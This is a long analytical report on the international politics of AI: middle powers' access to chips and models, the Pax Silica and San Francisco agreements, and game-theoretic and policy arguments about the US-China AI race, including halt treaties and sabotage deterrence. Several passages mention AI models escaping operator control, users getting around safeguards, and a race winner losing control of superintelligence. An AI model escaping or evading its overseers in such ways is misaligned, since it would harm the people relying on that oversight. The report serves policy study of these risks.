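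In February 2025, China also launched a counterpart to Western governments' AI safety institutes, a network made up of existing research bodies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expected its influence to depend on how it handled obstacles at home and tensions abroad. The state's regulatory powers may matter more, because Chinese companies already have to register algorithms and undergo security assessments, which gives Beijing a way to hold back a dangerous model. Lu finds that Beijing has so far concentrated on regulating applications and placed few requirements on the underlying models. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that few leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations.

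### Russia's ambitions and means

Russia wants its own AI mainly to avoid relying on foreigners. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, leads the country's AI development. In December 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at the bank, compared countries that have their own large language models to a new nuclear club. He argued that Russia could not entrust confidential information to a foreign model.

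Russia has very little computing power for AI. Its AI strategy, which the government revised in February 2024, aims to raise the power of its supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to one exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. Supercomputer ratings normally use high-precision arithmetic, at which an Nvidia H100 chip performs 34 to 67 trillion operations a second. The 2030 target therefore equals roughly 15,000 to 30,000 H100s, less than 0.2% of the world's current total of about 17 million.

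Sanctions explain much of Russia's chip shortage. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Nvidia stopped selling to Russia and TSMC stopped making chips for Russian designers, and Russian factories can't make comparable ones. Middlemen have still supplied some advanced chips. Bloomberg found trade records showing that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 advanced Dell servers between April and August 2024. At eight AI chips per server, that is nearly 9,000 chips, enough to train a respectable model but far too few to compete at the frontier.

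Russian developers save compute by building on Chinese work. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, used the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen as the starting point for training its YandexGPT 5 Pro model. In November 2025 Sberbank released an open-weight version of its GigaChat model that has 702 billion parameters and a design similar to DeepSeek's. Sberbank trained the parameters itself, so GigaChat is closer than YandexGPT to the national model that Vedyakhin wants. Both companies' models work well in Russian, which is what most of their users need.

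Russia has also lost many of the people who could have built more. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, estimated in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, had left that year and not returned. Yandex split in two in 2024, when its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, and many engineers stayed with the parent, now called Nebius, which rents out AI chips. In September 2025 Nebius won a $17.4 billion contract from Microsoft.

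Russia has looked to China and the BRICS group of emerging economies for help with AI. In December 2024 Vladimir Putin announced an AI alliance with BRICS partners, and soon afterwards he ordered the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China. Joining WAICO gives Russia another forum for cooperation. These efforts do not solve Russia's main problem, a shortage of advanced chips, because China is short of them too. Russia can, however, download open-weight models without anyone's permission.

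### Russia's case against a ban on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so Russia can block a treaty however weak its AI industry is. Russia has long opposed a binding ban.

Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, and they remain responsible for the result. Supporters of a treaty answer that the laws assume a person makes these judgements, and that nobody may be clearly to blame when software makes them in ways its operators could not foresee.

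Russia also argues that states cannot ban autonomous weapons before defining them. It would define them as only those unmanned systems that carry out combat missions without any operator involvement, and it considers a ban premature because such weapons hardly exist. It fears that a broader definition would cover drones already in service and hold back civilian technology. But a treaty based on Russia's narrow definition would not cover most of the weapons that worry other states.

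Russian diplomats add that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators and so spare civilians. That may prove true, but it is a prediction about future weapons, and Russia says predictions of harm from the same weapons are too speculative to justify a treaty.

Russia accepts the principle of human control but wants each state to decide how to apply it. A state might limit a weapon's targets, range or operating time, or keep the ability to switch it off. These are real safeguards, and some supporters of a treaty propose similar ones. But without common rules, an opponent cannot know which limits Russia has set, or whether it has set any.

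## The choices facing Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom can buy American AI chips openly, which Russia cannot, but they have no prospect of matching the United States or China. Private investors put a combined $11.3 billion into the three countries' AI companies in 2025, about 4% of what American companies received. All three rely on the United States for defence. It keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and gives Israel $3.8 billion a year in military aid, and British nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles. Each government therefore has to decide how much AI to build for itself, how much to buy from American companies, and how closely to follow American policy toward China.

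In June 2026 the three countries saw how quickly they could lose access to American AI models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic then switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The order did not exempt allies. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), it covered even the cyber defenders of partner countries, and the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the order.

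### South Korea: memory and a model of its own

South Korea has the strongest bargaining position of the three, because SK Hynix and Samsung earn more than four-fifths of the world's revenue from high-bandwidth memory. Micron, their one large American competitor, could not replace them soon.

South Korea would still find it hard to threaten an embargo on memory chips. The main buyers are Nvidia and other American chip designers, so it would give up the most profitable business its companies have ever had. The companies could not simply sell to China instead, because American rules restrict those sales. Washington could also retaliate by withholding the American machines that Korean memory factories use. The chips are more useful as protection, because the United States cannot seriously harm SK Hynix or Samsung without raising the price of its own data centres.

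The companies' factories in China show how far that protection goes. Samsung makes flash storage in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes ordinary DRAM in Wuxi and flash storage in Dalian. These plants account for a large share of each company's output and need American tools and spare parts. In October 2023 the Biden administration gave both companies standing permission to ship these tools there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced in August 2025 that the permission would end on 31 December. Without a replacement, the companies would have needed a licence for each shipment.

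Washington then approved a year's worth of shipments for 2026. The plants kept running, but BIS had already said that it did not intend to license tools for expanding or upgrading them. A memory factory that cannot upgrade gradually becomes uncompetitive, and the companies now have to seek permission again each year. Washington stopped short of closing the plants, which would have made memory scarcer everywhere, but South Korea's leverage seems to have gained it little more than time.

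The South Korean government is paying for a domestic alternative to American and Chinese models. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, NC AI and Upstage, and gave them chips and data to build general-purpose models. Their target was 95% of the performance of the best foreign models. The government planned to eliminate teams in stages, and in January 2026 it dropped NC AI and, more surprisingly, Naver, the country's largest internet company. It decided that Naver's model was not independent enough because it used a component of Alibaba's Qwen that converts images into a form the model can process.

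The ruling was strict, because Qwen's parameters are open to download and China could not have cut Naver off. South Korea would still have lost practice in building every part of a model itself, which matters if Chinese companies stop publishing their best work. Russia's Yandex made the opposite choice and built its model on Qwen.

South Korea's government budgeted about 10 trillion won ($7.5 billion) for AI in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. In October 2025 the American company Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 Blackwell chips over several years. The government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai are each to get up to 50,000, and Naver is to get 60,000. A Blackwell chip is equivalent to a little over two H100s, so the whole order equals about 3.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It would make South Korea a substantial AI power, though not by American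 or Chinese standards, and the chips would run on Nvidia's software.

South Korea also regulates AI more than the United States does. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, label realistic fakes, and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations have extra safety duties, but nearly all Korean models fall below that threshold. The law exempts national defence. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A fine that small will not deter Google or OpenAI. Stricter enforcement could also cause trouble with Washington, because Seoul promised in November 2025 that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies.

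### The United Kingdom: testing other countries' models

The United Kingdom has no memory industry to bargain with. Its most distinctive asset is the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its researchers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, how easily users can get around the model's safeguards, and whether it might escape its operators' control. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute tests the most powerful models before release.

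This gives the British government early knowledge of what is coming, including attacks that British banks and hospitals may soon face. It also gives British officials a reason to talk to people they might not otherwise meet. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping the country in touch with both the United States and China, but finds it in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies let the institute test their models voluntarily. If it became a regulator, it could insist on seeing a model, but companies might then show it only what the law required.

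The institute's findings are credible partly because they are unfavourable to the whole industry. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Yet the institute depends on access to foreign models. According to Chatham House, American limits on foreign access shut out safety institutes outside the United States, among others. If the June order had lasted, British officials would have had to judge the most capable models largely from what Americans told them.

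In October 2026 the government gave the institute an extra £120 million, a large addition for a body that had been spending about £66 million a year. The money was part of a package that Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, puts at more than £600 million. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), it also included:

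- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- £130 million for cyber defence, divided between a "National Cyber Shield" and a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure;
- £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, justified the spending by saying that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas". But the biosecurity laboratory will use up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI and Anthropic models, twice what the government is putting into the laboratory. The credits are a good bargain for British scientists, but they leave a national security laboratory dependent on two American companies.

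Compute follows the same pattern. The UK's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. The government plans to expand public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Private plans are much bigger. When Donald Trump visited in September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft, and Nvidia said that it and its partners would install up to 120,000 chips in the country.

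During the same visit the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. They agreed to cooperate on AI research and to have their testing institutes work together on ways of measuring AI models. The deal is not legally binding. In December 2025 Washington suspended work on it because of trade disputes, including those over Britain's food standards and its tax on large technology companies. London had hoped that a shared interest in AI would make the relationship more stable, but the Trump administration was willing to use AI cooperation to get concessions on food.

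### Israel: engineers the leaders need

Israeli engineers design some of the hardware that American companies train their models on. In 2020 Nvidia paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli maker of the networking equipment that lets thousands of chips work on one model. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company that Amazon bought in 2015, designs Amazon's AI chips. Nvidia and Amazon would struggle to replace these teams, but the designs belong to American companies and fall under American export rules, so the Israeli government cannot withhold them.

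The army trains many of the people who start Israel's technology companies. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence branch, selects talented conscripts at 18 and gives them problems in data analysis and computer security that few civilians their age see. Four veterans of Israeli military intelligence founded the cloud security company Wiz, which Google agreed in March 2025 to buy for $32 billion. Since October 2023 many start-ups have moved into defence, where the army can try a product in combat within months. American buyers often acquire the successful companies, which is a drawback for Israel.

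Israel's public spending on civilian AI is modest. The national programme has a budget of about 1 billion shekels (some $300 million) over several years, including a grant toward a national supercomputer. The government chose Nebius, Yandex's former owner, to build and operate the supercomputer. Nebius opened an Israeli data centre in 2025 with about 4,000 Blackwell chips. South Korea's government alone expects more than ten times as many chips.

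Israel has also had less secure access to American chips than the other two. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. South Korea and the United Kingdom were in the top tier, with no national limit. Israel was in the second, where most countries could import the equivalent of only about 50,000 advanced chips over three years without special arrangements. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before the limits took effect. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) reports that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had objected to being in the second tier.

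American companies can cut off the Israeli military too. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped supplying some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon, another American company. Israel has had little freedom to turn to China instead. It cancelled the sale of a radar aircraft to China in 2000 under American pressure, and a few years later the United States objected to Israeli work on Harpy drones that China had already bought.

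### Pax Silica and the November pact

Since December 2025 the United States has tried to organise its partners through Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to finished models. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the seven founding signatories, alongside the United States, Japan, Singapore and Australia, and counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate document about spreading the use of AI, had 35 signatories by then. Signing it is less demanding for a government than joining Pax Silica.

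The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, does not mention China. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to protect investors from "overcapacity" and "dumping", which are common Western complaints about Chinese industry. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to the whole range of AI technology. Six months later, the American order on Anthropic's models shut those partners out. When The National asked about this for *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), the State Department replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technology "are not mutually exclusive". That is true, but British and Korean officials cannot tell from it when access might stop again.

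The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, considers Pax Silica more generous than the AI Diffusion Framework because it chooses members for what they can contribute and does not rank them. South Korea brings chip manufacturing, while Israel and the United Kingdom bring specialised chip design. Members get help buying American AI products, but foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the export packages the Commerce Department is putting together, so a company like Naver could be a customer but not a partner. Members also still depend on non-members for minerals. When the Atlantic Council was writing, the Netherlands and Taiwan had taken part without signing, which left out the makers of EUV machines and nearly all leading AI chips.

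On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed on two sorts of asset to protect in the supply chain for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI:

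- Sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capacity whose theft or transfer could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.
- Critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The ten countries affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". They called for stronger enforcement of each country's own rules and proposed five working groups on subjects ranging from AI adoption to supply-chain security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. The Korean news report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) adds that Washington expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden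 to sign the following week.

For South Korea, the definition of sensitive technology matters most. "Manufacturing capacity" and "knowledge" could easily cover a memory factory in Wuxi and the engineers who run it. If the working groups interpret these terms broadly, Seoul will have helped to create an argument against its own companies' plants. But it will also have a say in how the terms are interpreted, whereas it had no say when BIS withdrew the standing permission.

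China's Foreign Ministry repeated its objection to exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, made the case at length, arguing that excluding China would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a large market, and that American controls had already helped Chinese chipmakers to grow. It also quoted a Spanish think tank to dismiss Pax Silica as a set of principles with no means of carrying them out. But that judgement dates from January and concerned the founding text, and the November signatories at least proposed groups to carry out the principles.

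### Whether they can choose, or mediate

In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they would probably lose their place in the American coalition if they joined China's rival framework. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." A Chinese spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that every country had the right to choose its partners. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's World AI Cooperation Organization had meanwhile grown from 29 members to 38.

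Many middle powers would rather not choose sides. Science and Technology Daily cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found them "joining everything". That is easier for a country that buys its AI from both sides and hosts no American troops that Washington could withdraw. Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the American texts in both December 2025 and November 2026, and Washington or an American company has already shown each of them that it can withhold something important.

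The dependence claim is therefore largely right about technology but weaker about policy. South Korea passed an AI law that the Trump administration would not have proposed, and the United Kingdom funds safety research while American officials prefer to talk about opportunity. Washington has tolerated both, perhaps because neither costs American companies much.

Those who think such states could broker an agreement between the rivals point mainly to the United Kingdom. In 2027 it will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, and South Korea is due to follow in 2028. Both countries have also hosted international AI summits. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).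 The Straits Times reports that he wants a G20 deal in 2027.

A host can set an agenda and keep people talking, but the rivals have shown little need for one. They agreed on the 2026 incident warnings directly with each other. Chatham House finds that the Trump administration prefers bilateral deals to multilateral ones. Burnham made his appeal two weeks after his government signed a pact that Beijing regards as an exclusive bloc. Israel, which is even more closely tied to Washington, has hardly any claim to be a mediator.

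The United Kingdom has a better chance of helping with the technical side of an agreement. If Washington and Beijing ever agree not to release models above some level of danger, they will need a way to measure it, and each will distrust a test the other designed. The UK's AI Security Institute has spent three years developing such tests. For China to accept them, the institute would probably have to test Chinese models as thoroughly as American ones and publish enough of its methods for Chinese scientists to check. It would also need its access to American models to be protected from orders like June's.

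## The view that the race itself is the danger

Many researchers think that rivalry over AI makes every country less safe, including the one in the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for the United States: it could lose the race, the race could start a war, or the winner could lose control of the AI it built. People who want the United States to stay ahead worry most that it will lose. Their critics answer that speeding up to avoid losing makes war and loss of control more likely.

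### The security dilemma

The argument draws on an older idea in international relations. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that a state that makes itself safer often unintentionally makes others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have few such harmless measures. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon against them and often overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and trade already were to their own navy. Two states can come to threaten each other in this way even if both would be content with the status quo.

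Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that the rivalry arises because states can hardly tell AI's civilian uses from its military ones. Chinese planners therefore have to treat even an American data centre built for chatbots as a possible military asset.

Restrictions can cause alarm too. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. A moderator's ruling is poor evidence of what Beijing would do, but the problem raised in the simulation is real, because Beijing does not accept that the controls are defensive.

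Rendall and colleagues describe several ways the race could lead to war. A state that fears falling behind may let AI make military decisions, perhaps even about nuclear weapons, faster than people can check them. Governments can count a rival's missiles but not its AI capabilities, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might also attack while it still could. This last possibility is the most doubtful. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even from superintelligence, and leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it.

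### A game with numbers

A simple game shows why two states might race even though both would prefer not to. Each chooses to restrain its AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily and take risks without getting ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table lists A's result first.

| | B restrains | B races |
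|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does not solve it, because A would gain by racing even if A were certain that B would hold back.

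Now suppose that racing alone brings only 2. If A expects B to hold back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 2 by racing, so neither state has a reason to break mutual restraint. But if A expects B to race, A should still race, because racing brings 1 and holding back brings 0. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

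The result now depends on trust. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is more than one half.

Jervis thought that fear of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma, and the game supports this. If a state that restrains itself alone gets 0.5 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice once the state is a little over one-third confident that its rival will do the same. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans disagreed about whether they were in that position when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters expected catastrophe.

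The risk of losing control of AI could lower the reward for racing alone. Suppose a state that races alone gets 4 if it controls its AI and 0 if it does not. If the risk of losing control exceeds 25%, racing alone brings less on average than the 3 from mutual restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. With these payoffs, a leader who accepted his estimate would race.

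However, the arithmetic assigns a catastrophe the same value as showing restraint alone, so it counts the ruin of civilisation as no worse than losing to China. If a catastrophe counts as −10, racing stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 7%. Whether racing seems worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how leaders compare the two outcomes. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

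Repetition can also make restraint stable, even if a state that races alone gets 4 points. Suppose the states play many rounds, and each would respond to a breach by racing from then on. A state that cheats gains one point once and loses two in every later round. A state therefore has no reason to cheat if it cares at least a third as much about each round as about the one before. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the competition is this open-ended. AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, they write, and rivals soon copy each advance. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. But if Amodei is right that a temporary lead could become permanent, there may be no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

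### How competition reduces safety

In these games a state either races or restrains itself, but a developer can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

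A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red".

The level of safety, *s*, depends on what the teams know. If *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each such win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. When μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on cutting safety,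 so the teams have less reason to take risks.

If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. When the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing *s* − Δ, which is also the runner-up's chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, and at that point the runner-up stops trying to overtake. A leader only 0.4 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) will therefore choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster.

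The table gives the overall chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, with μ set at 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Teams that know they are weak cut corners to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts corners to stay in front. When enmity and μ are both low, however, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy hinders the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

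These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Whoever finishes first wins outright, and the race happens only once.
- Precautions always cost speed.
- The risk depends only on the winner's precautions.
- All teams are equally hostile to one another and choose their safety rationally.

The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on two questionable assumptions. Arbel and Tokson would reject the assumption of an outright win. The assumption about precautions is too simple, since customers and armies want AI that does what they ask, and some safety work helps a company compete.

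The model partly supports the case for a large American lead, because a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. But it also shows that pursuing that lead could backfire by increasing enmity. A leader 0.4 ahead at an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If export controls increased its lead to 0.6 but doubled the enmity to 1, its safety level would fall to 0.6.

Rendall and colleagues have other objections to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use part of it to work on safety. They argue that the plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. It also requires the American government to care about alignment, and they see little sign that it does. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

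### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They think a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a unilateral American pause, and somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. Under their draft, the United States and China would therefore lead a coalition that tried to include every country and put pressure on those that refused.

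The draft would prohibit training any new model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly four times the upper limit. People could continue using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

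The most controversial part of the proposal by Scher and colleagues is a ban on research into better general-purpose AI. They admit that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute would not last without one. Better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, below even the threshold for monitoring. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to watch through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

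Critics can object that neither government would sign, because the draft would require Washington to give up its technological lead and both countries to accept intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, but reply that leaders who understood even a 10% risk of extinction would find it, and that states can start with smaller steps, such as transparency measures. This reply is reasonable, but it does not address a further problem that Jervis identified, which is that leaders cannot bind their successors. A halt lasting decades would have to survive many changes of leader, and any new leader might doubt the danger.

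Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, whatever states do about AI chips. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but a government can hide a few dozen researchers more easily than thousands of chips. They think joint research on AI safety might succeed where more ambitious agreements fail, because whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it.

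Delay also makes the draft harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Rendall and colleagues think this automation may already have begun with AI coding agents. If so, an agreement signed now would need stricter controls than the 2025 draft contains.

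### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to stop the race without a treaty in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang then ran the company Scale AI. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025): no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and it would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened. If each side knew this, both might hold back. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

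In the two-state game, the threat lowers the reward for racing alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the possible means of carrying it out as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the plan also requires each state to limit its own development, though MIRI thinks the plan needs changes before deterrence could work.

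Many critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the threat would be credible. Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts. They are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing data centres might be, but it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They concede that a government might take the risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

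AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* centrally objects that a state may not be able to tell when a rival's project is close to succeeding. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, it has to act before the rival's project succeeds, on incomplete information about software in the rival's buildings. The threat is useless if the state waits too long, but acting too soon may start a needless war.

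Better security would make the problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became hard to sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks, a dangerously unstable situation. MAIM therefore works best if data centres stay vulnerable, but every AI company has good reasons to protect its own. Jervis also found that vulnerable states tend to be suspicious and quick to strike.

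Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would be tempted to sabotage a threatening project even without a doctrine for it, so the practical choice is whether they do so in a panic or under rules both sides understand. This is a good argument for agreeing on what counts as a threatening project, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage alone would prevent one.

### Whether the race is partly a story

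Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, questions whether the United States and China are in a race for global dominance through AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length. He argues that the story of this race began as a fiction, largely remains one, and comes almost entirely from the West. In his view, the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Many of the people who promote the story also profit from it, through investments, government contracts or lighter regulation.

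Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars, warning them of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. In January 2025 Wang, who soon afterwards co-wrote the MAIM proposal, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War".

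The greater worry is that talk of a race could create one. Arbel and Tokson describe how each side's investment looks like a threat to the other, which invests more in response and so confirms the original fear. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning in a collection of essays from Cambridge. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, Transformer reports, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for dominance, made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

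The race may still be real even if some people profit from saying so. Several leading Chinese companies want to build AGI, whatever their government's priorities. A security dilemma can also arise without anyone lying, because each side can be alarmed by what the other is able to do. Talk of a race has not prevented cooperation either. In September 2026 Trump was still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and that month he and Xi agreed to the incident warnings.

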